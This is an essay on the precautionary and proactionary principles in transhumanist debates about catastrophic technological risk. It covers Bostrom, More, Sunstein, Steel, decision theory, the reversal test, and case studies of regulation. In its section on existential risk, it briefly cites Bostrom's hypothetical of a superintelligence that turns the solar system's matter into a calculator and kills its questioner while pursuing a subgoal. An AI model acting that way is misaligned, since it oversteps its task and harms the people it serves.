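# The Precautionary and Proactionary Principles in Transhumanist Thinking about Catastrophic Risk

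## Background: transhumanism, existential risk and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are rival rules for deciding what to do about a new technology when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. The precautionary principle came out of European environmental policy in the 1970s and 1980s. Its various versions share the idea that serious possible harm can justify restraint before scientists have established that the harm will occur. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed replacing it with the proactionary principle, under which people may innovate unless somebody can justify stopping them.

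The dispute over the two principles was partly a dispute among transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. More wrote as a transhumanist, but not all transhumanists took his side. Some, most notably the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, were among the first to argue in detail that technology could end humanity, and Bostrom wanted the most dangerous technologies held back.

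### Transhumanism and its two organizations

In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) tried out a one-sentence definition of transhumanism for use in conversation. It combines a forecast that technology will dramatically transform the human condition with a judgement that using rational methods to overcome our biological limits is good. Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to extend human capacities, often accept the forecast but not the judgement, and worry more that the technology will work than that it will fail. The forecast also explains why transhumanists started thinking about catastrophe early, since anyone who expects technology powerful enough to remake the species has reason to ask what harm it could do.

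Bostrom's introductory essay *What is Transhumanism?* (1998) presents future technology as both promising and dangerous. Bostrom listed changes he thought readers would soon hear about: superintelligent machines, greatly extended lives, the uploading of minds into computers, and molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, some of them able to copy themselves. He supposed that several of these might become feasible within about seventy years. The same list includes the extinction of intelligent life. Bostrom judged the risks to be as large as the benefits, and gave the example of terrorists obtaining nanotechnology before anyone has built a defence against it. He still offered transhumanism as the alternative to what he called a "ban-the-new approach". In a 2001 postscript, he reported that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides, and he called planning against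 destructive uses a central concern.

More had begun to organize people around such ideas a decade earlier. He and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy). The institute ran conferences and an email list. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), many people first encountered transhumanist views through the list in the mid-1990s. Early extropianism had a clear libertarian flavour. One of its principles was "spontaneous order", which More later replaced with "open society".

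More was less reckless about technology than this may suggest. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so long as nobody stifled progress out of fear of the unfamiliar. He distrusted the authority that would enforce the caution. He argued that no group of experts can understand and control the complexity of a whole society, and that reform should be piecemeal and voluntary. Anyone who believes this will see a regulator with the power to hold back a technology as a further source of danger. By 2003, in *Principles of Extropy*, More was using the word "proaction" for optimism that leads to action, a year before he named the Proactionary Principle.

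Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the second organization, the World Transhumanist Association, in early 1998. Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gave its aim as turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline. In its mission statement, the association promised to make the public aware of the benefits "but also the risks" of the technologies involved. The founders wanted to include transhumanists of all political views and to avoid the cultishness that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Its secretary, the sociologist James Hughes, argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments regulate new technologies for safety and ensure that everyone has access to them. This was the clearest difference from the extropians, who gave the state a much smaller role.

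The division between libertarian enthusiasts and cautious academics was not clean, though, because the two organizations shared members. Bostrom founded one of them, so he is not a neutral source on this history. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) had 22 authors, including both More and Bostrom. An early version, which Bostrom reprinted in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, shows what the two camps could agree on. Its third point is that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by embracing it than by trying to ban it. Its fifth point names two tragedies: losing the benefits to "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and the extinction of intelligent life in some disaster or war involving advanced technology. The declaration gives no guidance for cases where avoiding one makes the other more likely. The March 2009 version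 omits the sentence about bans, and instead warns that not all change is progress and calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. A car theft is a personal risk that the victim can endure, while a genocide is a local risk that is terminal for its targets. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He did not count a conventional world war, or even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as existential, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

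Bostrom gives the example of a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks). Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. The programmers intend no harm, but they have let a subgoal, gathering the means to calculate, replace the goal it was supposed to serve. Bostrom ranked this fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He offered this rough ranking only as a basis for discussion.

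Under the second half of the definition, a disaster can be existential even if nobody dies. Bostrom used "crunch" for a future in which human life goes on but humanity never develops into something posthuman. A world that permanently gave up advanced technology might therefore have suffered an existential disaster, however comfortable its inhabitants, so the definition does not favour caution as such. This reasoning depends on thinking that a posthuman future is worth having, and a reader who sees no great loss in remaining human can accept the first half of the definition but doubt the second. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field that grew from Bostrom's paper, trace its view of humanity's potential to transhumanism and to a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being.

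Bostrom also held that whether something counts as a risk depends on the best estimate available when a decision has to be made. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out at the time. A danger may therefore call for precaution even if it later turns out never to have existed.

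### The precautionary principle in three parts

People often sum up the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry". It is motivated partly by past failures such as the handling of asbestos. Regulators long disregarded the chance that asbestos damaged the lungs because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time the proof came, it was too late for many of those who had breathed it in. But the slogan is too vague to guide a regulator's decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most formulations of the principle share three elements, which are harm, uncertainty and action. If an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for the threat reaches a certain level, then someone must respond in a certain way. Changing any one of these elements produces a different rule.

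Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent beside a river, and the solvent has killed some fish in a laboratory tank.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in which threats of harm they cover. The loss of some fish from a stock that will recover in a season counts under a rule that covers any harm to the environment, but it may not count under one that covers only serious or irreversible damage.

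Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much evidence of a threat they require before regulators can act. Suppose a solvent kills fish in a test tank. If regulators must first show that it kills fish in the river itself, they have to wait for those fish to die. If a plausible mechanism is enough, they can act on the tank result. The philosopher David Resnik requires threats to be plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for taking them seriously. He doesn't require any particular probability, and he allows that a threat may be plausible even if we think it almost impossible that it will occur. A still weaker condition, requiring only that someone can imagine the harm, would be met by almost any activity.

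Versions of the precautionary principle differ in the response they require. The mildest only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Resnik asks for "reasonable measures", which should, among other things, be effective, proportionate to the threat and worth their cost. Under the strictest versions, regulators would forbid a solvent, for example, until the factory had shown that it was safe.

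A precautionary law can require firms to look for alternatives without prohibiting anything. The newsletter *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) presented as a model a 1989 Massachusetts law that covers some 900 industrial chemicals. Firms that use enough of these chemicals must regularly study how they could use less, but need not adopt any particular alternative. Between 1990 and 1995, companies in the state cut their emissions of toxic chemicals by more than two thirds and their use of them by a fifth, and industry saved about 15 million dollars. Tickner, who reported the figures, was arguing for more such laws and gave no comparison with states that had none, so the law may not account for all of these gains.

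Two texts have served as the standard examples of the principle, and they differ in all three elements. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. States are to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Logically, this is quite modest, because it rules out only one argument for delay. A government can still decline a measure it finds too expensive for the good it would do without breaching the principle.

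The second is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed in Racine, Wisconsin, on 23 to 25 January 1998. It applies when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. People should then take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some causal links, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The participants added that the process of applying the principle must be open and democratic, include those whom the activity might affect, and examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

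| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge | Less than full scientific certainty | Gaps in the evidence of cause and effect |
| Response | Do not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures; the proponent carries the burden of proof |

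Philosophers and lawyers call rules like Rio's *weak* precaution and rules like Wingspread's *strong* precaution. The difference matters because an objection that defeats the strong version may not apply to the weak one. Even the strong version has no settled standard of evidence. In their fact sheet, Raffensperger and colleagues called for action when "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" gives good reason to expect harm. A few pages later in the same newsletter, Tickner described the principle as acting on suspicion rather than proof. In many cases, there is enough evidence to suspect harm but not enough to meet the fact sheet's standard.

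### Burden of proof and expected value

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it falls short. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the conveners' report of the meeting, criticized existing policy for giving new products the benefit of the doubt and leaving victims to prove afterwards that a product had injured them. Medicines were already an exception, since a manufacturer in the United States has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

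A dispute over organic farming illustrates the contrast. American officials had proposed to let organic farmers use a highly soluble form of nitrogen until nitrate levels in a neighbouring well rose over two or more crop years, when they would have to stop or change the practice. Organic certifiers had mostly refused such materials from the outset. Because the proposed rule relied on evidence from the well, the water would already be worse by the time a farmer had to act.

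Another way to decide is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose again that a regulator is considering the solvent, this time with invented numbers. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless and the public gains 30 million dollars from its use, and a 10 per cent chance that it poisons the water supply and the public loses 200 million. Keeping it off the market has a value of zero either way. The expected value of allowing it, in millions of dollars, is (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 200) = 7, so a regulator who goes by expected value allows it.

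Suppose the regulator now decides by burden of proof and requires 95 per cent confidence. If the objectors have to prove harm, they fail, since they can show only a 10 per cent chance of it, and the solvent goes on sale. If the firm has to prove safety, it also fails, since it can show only a 90 per cent chance of safety, and the solvent stays off the market. With the same evidence, the decision depends entirely on who has to provide the proof.

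| Chance of poisoning | Expected value of allowing it (millions) | Decision by expected value | Objectors must prove harm | Firm must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +23.1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 10% | +7 | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| 20% | −16 | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
| 96% | −190.8 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

The burden of proof makes no difference where the evidence is strong in either direction, but in the middle rows either placement can lead to the wrong decision. Putting the burden on the firm blocks a product worth having when the chance of poisoning is 10 per cent, and putting it on the objectors lets through a product not worth having when the chance is 20 per cent. These errors arise because a fixed standard of proof accounts for the probability of harm but ignores its size. With these stakes, the break-even chance of poisoning is about 13 per cent, so a regulator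 could reach the same decisions as an expected-value calculation by requiring 87 per cent confidence from the firm that its product is safe, instead of 95. If the possible loss were a thousand times greater, the break-even chance would drop to roughly 0.015 per cent, and the firm would have to be almost certain. An expected-value calculation can therefore be as restrictive as strong precaution when the possible loss is enormous.

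All this assumes that someone can assign a probability to poisoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes decisions under *risk*, where we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from decisions under *uncertainty*, where we know the outcomes but not their precise probabilities, and decisions under *ignorance*, where we don't know all the outcomes. Expected value is best suited to decisions under risk. Defenders of precaution often present their principle as a guide for the other two, and some of them turn it into maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A regulator who followed maximin would forbid the solvent in every row of the table, including the first. Bostrom avoids the difficulty by using subjective estimates, which a person can always form, even from little evidence. The dispute is partly about whether such estimates deserve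 any weight when the technology does not yet exist.

### Chronology

- **January 1998.** The Wingspread participants agree their statement. Eight days after the meeting ends, Bostrom announces the World Transhumanist Association.
- **2000.** The computer scientist Bill Joy publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy argues for relinquishment, that is, for deliberately giving up lines of research that are too dangerous, and names artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetics.
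- **2001–2002.** Bostrom writes the first version of "Existential Risks" in 2001 and publishes the paper the following year in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Beard and Torres date the beginning of existential risk studies as a unified field to it.
- **2004.** The Extropy Institute holds the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference. The first text of More's proactionary principle grows out of the discussions there.
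- **2005.** More publishes a revised version of the principle.

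## The transhumanist case against the precautionary principle

More published the first version of the proactionary principle together with an attack on the precautionary principle, which it was meant to replace. *The Proactionary Principle* lists six "weak spots" of the precautionary principle and concludes that every version of it is skewed against technological progress. How much of the attack succeeds depends on which version More was attacking.

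### The version under attack

Max More distinguished weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones by whether the harm has to be serious or irreversible, and he noted that some, such as the Rio Declaration, cover only cost-effective measures. But next to the Wingspread text he printed an unattributed "alternative formulation" that would permit no new technology "unless we can scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result".

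This formulation is far stronger than the Rio text, which allows a government to license a technology whose safety is in doubt, as long as it does not use the doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The stronger version would require the government to forbid practically everything, since nobody can prove that a new product, even a bicycle, will never hurt anyone.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) lists four versions of the principle, which he takes from Richard Stewart. More's formulation is stricter than the strictest of the four.

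| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not rule out regulation |
| Margin of safety | Keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted ill effects |
| Best available technology | If an activity might do substantial harm, use the best available technology, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |
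| Prohibitory | If an activity might do substantial harm, prohibit it, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |
| More's "alternative formulation" | Prohibit every new technology until someone proves that it will do no harm |

Rio belongs in the top row, but some environmentalists came close to the bottom one. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee that when an activity poses a risk of significant damage and the science is uncertain, it should wait until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. So More was not inventing an opponent, although even this speaker applied the rule only to risks of *significant* damage. More also claimed that the precautionary principle, if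 widely applied in the past, would have left us without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays, which follows from his own formulation but not from Rio's.

### The six objections

Max More's first objection is that people who use the principle *assume the worst case*. In his view, they judge a new technology by the worst harm it might do and assume that going without it can do no serious harm. This objection fits the declaration of the First European Seas at Risk Conference, under which a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is serious enough. It does not fit the Rio Declaration, which leaves governments free to consider how likely the damage is and what the remedy costs. It does not quite fit maximin either. Maximin ignores probabilities, but it does so for every option, and applying it properly means comparing the worst outcomes of them all, including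 banning the technology.

The objection about *known threats* is that money and attention are limited, so regulators who spend them on hypothetical dangers will have less for infection, hunger and other things that are already killing people. Stewart argued that worst-case assumptions inflate the apparent harm of poorly understood risks, and so draw resources towards whatever we know least about. The objection is strongest against Wingspread, under which any threat of harm calls for action. But it applies only where the two kinds of danger compete for the same resources. They do compete for the time of a regulator's inspectors, who can only examine so many things in a year, but a firm that has to pay for tests on a solvent would probably not have spent the money on mosquito nets otherwise.

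More also accused the principle's supporters of treating restriction as harmless. Richer populations are healthier, he argued, so a rule that slows the economy will cause deaths. Sunstein gives one estimate that a life is lost for every 7.25 million dollars that regulation costs, and another that puts the figure at 15 million. In 2001 the American government was considering whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over 200 million dollars a year. On these estimates, the spending might cause roughly 13 to 28 deaths a year. Estimates of the lives the new limit would save ran from 5 to 112. It might therefore prevent several times as many deaths as it caused, or fewer than it caused.

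Sunstein did not endorse the estimates, and he cited two economists, Paul Portney and Robert Stavins, who thought such effects possible but unlikely. If these effects are real, they count against any version of the precautionary principle that ignores costs. But the Rio Declaration includes a cost-effectiveness clause, and under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, officials should examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

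More's charge of *favouring nature over humanity* rests partly on the work of the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that nearly all the dangerous chemicals we are exposed to are natural. In *Better Never?*, Sam Kazman (2003), general counsel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, where he ran a project against overregulation, uses Ames's example of coffee. Coffee contains over a thousand known chemicals. Scientists had tested whether 22 of them cause cancer in laboratory animals, and 17 did, yet studies of coffee drinkers show no link with cancer. A regulator who would ban a synthetic chemical because of the same animal test but leaves coffee alone is applying two standards.

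More (2006) later conceded that the principle does not explicitly favour nature, but objected that its users apply it only to human technology and policy, never to viruses or hurricanes. The wording of the Wingspread Statement encourages this, because the statement applies only when "an activity" raises a threat. The Rio Declaration, however, refers to threats of damage without requiring that they come from technology.

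The objection to *shifting the burden of proof* applies to Wingspread and to the two lowest versions in Stewart's part of the table, but not to Rio. Kazman claimed that the weak and strong versions hardly differ in practice because the innovator carries the burden under both, but the Rio text has no such clause. More called the shift illegitimate. He thought it casts innovators as reckless before anyone has looked at the evidence, and lets activists impose their values without having to supply evidence. But his judgment depends on a premise about where the burden belongs, namely that the freedom to innovate is especially valuable. Someone who cares more about not being exposed to chemicals without consent will start from a different premise.

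There is also a practical case for putting the burden of proof on the firm, which knows its product best and can test it most cheaply. Sachs (2011) pointed out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle* that the main American statute on chemicals did not require any routine assessment of their risks. Evidence may not exist if nobody has to produce it. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) regard the burden of proof in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* as just a way to give some outcomes more weight than others. If they are right, it need not fall on the same side for every technology. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) demand near-certainty of safety from innovators in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, but only where the suspected harm is severe and would affect the general public.

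More took his last objection, the *departure from common law*, from Kazman. Under the common-law rules that Kazman describes, people may generally do as they like but must pay for the injuries they cause. An owner is not liable for the first bite of a dog that has never been violent, but is liable for every bite of a lion, however careful he has been. Somebody who asks a court for an injunction to stop an activity in advance must meet a high standard of proof, and may have to pay for the damage if the case later fails. More compared the precautionary principle to an injunction that needs no court and no proof, and for which nobody is held responsible afterwards.

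Liability works well for harm done by dogs, but it is a weaker protection when an injury takes decades to appear, when the victim cannot show who caused it, or when the person responsible cannot pay. Kazman's own history of radiation describes Marie and Pierre Curie giving vials of glowing material to their friends, and he thought some of them probably suffered for it. The objection is also rather broad, since it counts equally against drug licensing and every other rule that restrains people before they have hurt anyone. It largely fails against Rio, because a government could satisfy Rio by making polluters strictly liable.

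### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Max More thought that the precautionary principle leads in the wrong direction, while Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version gives no direction at all. Sunstein accepted weak versions, which he called truisms, though useful ones. Not everyone accepts them. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The strong version, which Sunstein rejected, requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

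But regulation creates plausible risks too. It can deprive people of something that would have helped them. A government that demands years of testing protects patients from bad drugs, but some will die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also drive people to a more dangerous substitute. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In parts of the United States, the cost of removing arsenic forced water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig private wells with worse water. And if the estimates of lives lost to regulatory spending are even plausible, any expensive rule is a risk to health. A principle that forbids plausible risks therefore forbids both the activity and its regulation, so a regulator could neither license a drug nor refuse to license it.

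Yet people who invoke the principle seldom feel paralysed. Sunstein argues that this is because they see only some of the risks. They weigh losses relative to the status quo more heavily than gains they have never had, tend to see nature as benign, and notice vivid dangers more than dull ones. This helps to reconcile his view with More's. Taken literally, the strong principle has no bias against technology, because it forbids everything equally, but it becomes biased when the people applying it count the risks of new technology and overlook the risks of going without it.

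A defender might compare precaution to insurance. Most people would rather lose 20 dollars for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,980, although the gamble costs them only 19.80 on average. Sunstein accepted that a democratic government may share this dislike of rare disasters. But the dislike gives no basis for choosing when every option risks disaster, as when nuclear power risks a reactor accident and fossil fuels risk global warming.

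### How defenders reply

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall thinks that Sunstein attacked a straw man. Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most published versions of the principle require serious harm, and in many historical cases one choice was much more harmful than the other. Regulating asbestos earlier, for instance, would have done much less harm than waiting did.

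Many defenders also require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. Hopster lists several names for this condition, including the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition rules out fanciful catastrophes, but Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it does not solve Sunstein's problem, because the side effects of a precaution may meet the same threshold. There is ample evidence, for example, that burning coal does harm.

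Stephen Gardiner took a different way out, by limiting the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. As a general rule it does not. Suppose that one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. If there is a 99 per cent chance of things going well, this means giving up an expected 14.9 for an expected 6.99. Gardiner therefore used maximin only where four conditions hold:

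- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. He thought that the dispute over climate policy was really about whether the four conditions hold.

A regulator who follows Gardiner will not be paralysed, since the rule applies only when the cautious option is acceptable. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice, it is justified under nearly every rule, and Gardiner's gives little guidance in the hard cases where precaution requires a large one. A transhumanist could add that the second condition is exactly what is in dispute, because people who expect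 technology to end ageing care very much about gains above the minimum.

Steel's own solution is to define proportionality more precisely, as consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly is better. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* describes how he would select a version. One first chooses a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle can recommend a precaution without also recommending against it.

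A rule that we should stop any activity if there is some scientific evidence that it causes serious harm would prohibit nuclear power. If the country would burn coal instead, the rule would also prohibit the ban on nuclear power, so the ban fails the consistency test. Regulators could then look for a precaution with milder side effects, such as better reactor containment, or require stronger evidence before the rule applies. In Steel's more political example, the principle cannot justify a preemptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend that war.

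This answers the charge of paralysis but makes the principle less distinctive. Sunstein had predicted that an amended principle would come to resemble cost-benefit analysis. Steel's version still differs, because he uses cost only to choose among acceptable precautions, not to decide whether to take one at all. He counts a technology's benefits only if losing them is a harm under the same version of the principle, whereas Max More would want them counted regardless.

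Proportionality can also require more precaution. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* describes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's test, under which a proportionate measure must be both strong enough to deal with the threat and reasonably necessary.

Defenders of weak precaution have to answer the opposite charge, that their principle is trivial. Steel replies that the principle rules out methods that cannot produce a decision under uncertainty. For example, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so officials should not insist on it where there are none. Koplin and colleagues grant that the weak principle may be philosophically empty but think it is useful in politics, since scientific uncertainty delayed action against lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke.

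Martin Peterson raised a logical objection, arguing that every serious formulation of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Randall answered that Peterson had assumed an ideal case, in which we can list all the outcomes, rank them and estimate their relative likelihood, whereas precaution is meant for cases where we cannot. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to those cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise decision rule, but less so for those who, like Randall, want a general principle that legislators then turn into particular rules.

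Transhumanists can defend enhancement without rejecting precaution. Koplin and colleagues examined gene editing in embryos, which also changes their descendants. Editing could cause mutations in the wrong place, the intended changes could have unexpected effects, and a gene that protects against one disease could make another more likely. The researchers accept that some plausible versions of the precautionary principle give extra weight to these threats, but they found none that would rule out the technology altogether. They thought that some versions might favour it, because failing to prevent genetic disease also threatens future generations.

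### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a test for whether someone opposes a change merely because it is a change. They defined *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. One of their examples is a survey that offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and the other with a much less reliable but cheaper one. Most customers in each group preferred the service they already had (60.2 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58.3 per cent of those with the unreliable one), and few chose the other group's service (5.7 and 5.8 per cent respectively).

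Suppose that doctors have a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. A critic objects that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask this critic whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence. A critic who says no, as almost everybody does, believes that intelligence is at a level where a small change in either direction would make the world worse. Few of the many possible levels can be optimal in this way, so the critic needs to explain why ours would be one of them. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

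Sometimes there is an explanation. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies, and the metric system may be better than American units without being worth the trouble of switching. The critic might also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord replied that uncertainty is not in itself a reason to leave things alone, because the results could also turn out better than expected. It counts against a change only if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. They added that more intelligent people might be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing dangers we have not yet understood, so declining the enhancement also carries risks.

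Bostrom and Ord offered a second thought experiment in reply to critics who object to the burdens of the transition. In it, a poison gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offer everyone a gene therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Surely we should accept. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will gradually become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. They argued that the resulting state is therefore better than the original one, and that moving to it would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

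The reversal test works best for a quantity that we could move a little in either direction. Bostrom and Ord acknowledged that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. They also assumed that the treatment was medically safe, which is usually what a regulator wants to know. The test is also of little use for a technology that does not exist yet. The number of self-copying nanomachines is zero and cannot go lower, so someone who thinks zero is the best number is not claiming that the current value happens to be the best point in the middle of a scale. Bostrom could therefore use the test to defend human enhancement and still want the most dangerous inventions held back.

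### What precaution has cost and saved

Several of these objections depend on the factual claim that precaution does more harm than it prevents. Both sides have argued this point mostly from selected examples. Kazman cited malaria, which was killing over a million people a year while the ban on the insecticide DDT remained, as he put it, sacrosanct. But the ban was never complete. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the World Health Organization still recommended DDT for malaria control, the treaty on persistent pollutants still allowed it, and countries were using over 5,000 tonnes a year against disease. Kazman also cited an estimate that American fuel-economy standards contributed to about 2,000 road deaths a year by making cars lighter. If this is right, those standards did serious harm, but they were meant to save fuel, not to guard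 against an unproven danger.

The agency's examples have the opposite slant. Its two volumes, from 2001 and 2013, are mainly histories of hazards such as asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco, where governments did too little despite early warnings. The first volume left out climate change because the subject was still too controversial. Histories chosen in this way can show that ignoring a warning is sometimes disastrous, but not how often warnings are right, because the warnings that came to nothing are mostly missing.

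In a chapter of the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and the danger later proved unreal. Only four met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, regulators had not acted, or regulation had exchanged one risk for another.

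This is good evidence that critics have used the term "false alarm" carelessly, but weaker evidence that precaution does more good than harm. Tickner, who sorted the cases with Hansen, was a long-standing advocate of the principle. They also counted cases without adding up costs, so a trivial mistake counts as much as a ruinous one. Most importantly, their definition of a false alarm excludes regulations that exchange one risk for another, which are exactly what More and Sunstein were complaining about. The agency's own volume describes how the European Community restricted tributyltin, a poison in ships' paint that was harming shellfish, in 1989. Manufacturers switched to other biocides that they believed to be milder, but these turned out to threaten coral reefs and seagrass.

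Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi tried to measure such an exchange of risks in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. Neidell and his colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used and how many more died in cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of the population, more than they attributed to the accident itself.

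The design is much stronger than a list of examples because it compares regions that faced the same accident but different prices. The comparison with the accident's death toll is less helpful, because shutting down the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. To judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, we should compare the 1,280 deaths with the number that would probably have resulted from keeping the reactors running. That requires the probability of another serious accident, which cannot be determined from the mortality figures.

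Estimates from food regulation also support the critics. Sunstein reports that European limits on aflatoxin, a natural poison that grows on stored crops, would prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists expected the same limits to reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 per cent. The people who would lose this income are much poorer than the people the limits protect. But scientists already knew that aflatoxin causes cancer, so regulators were setting a very low limit rather than acting before the evidence was in.

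Golden rice, which scientists have genetically modified to supply vitamin A, is the favourite example of how precaution can harm the poor. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used a model that gives a value to waiting for more information. They estimated that the perceived dangers must have amounted to at least 199 million dollars a year for about a decade to justify the delay in India. They put the health loss over that time at roughly 1.4 million years of healthy life. These figures assume that the rice was ready for farmers and that regulation kept it from them. But in 2014 breeders were still having trouble with varieties that yielded less than ordinary rice, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

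None of these studies measures whether precaution does more good than harm overall. They make it hard to argue that restriction is harmless or that most warnings are hysteria. They also show that restrictions can do harm by raising prices, pushing people to worse substitutes and withholding benefits, and a regulator facing an entirely new technology can check for the same harms.

The record is a much poorer guide to how often a new kind of technology will end in catastrophe. It takes a long time to judge whether an alarm was justified. For Resources for the Future's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur chose 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 so that a generation of later knowledge could settle many of them. No such knowledge exists for a technology without precedent, and estimates from theory are not always a good substitute. In its chapter on nuclear accidents,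 the European Environment Agency criticized regulators for relying on calculated probabilities that depended on their starting assumptions, and for failing to plan for the chain of failures at Fukushima.

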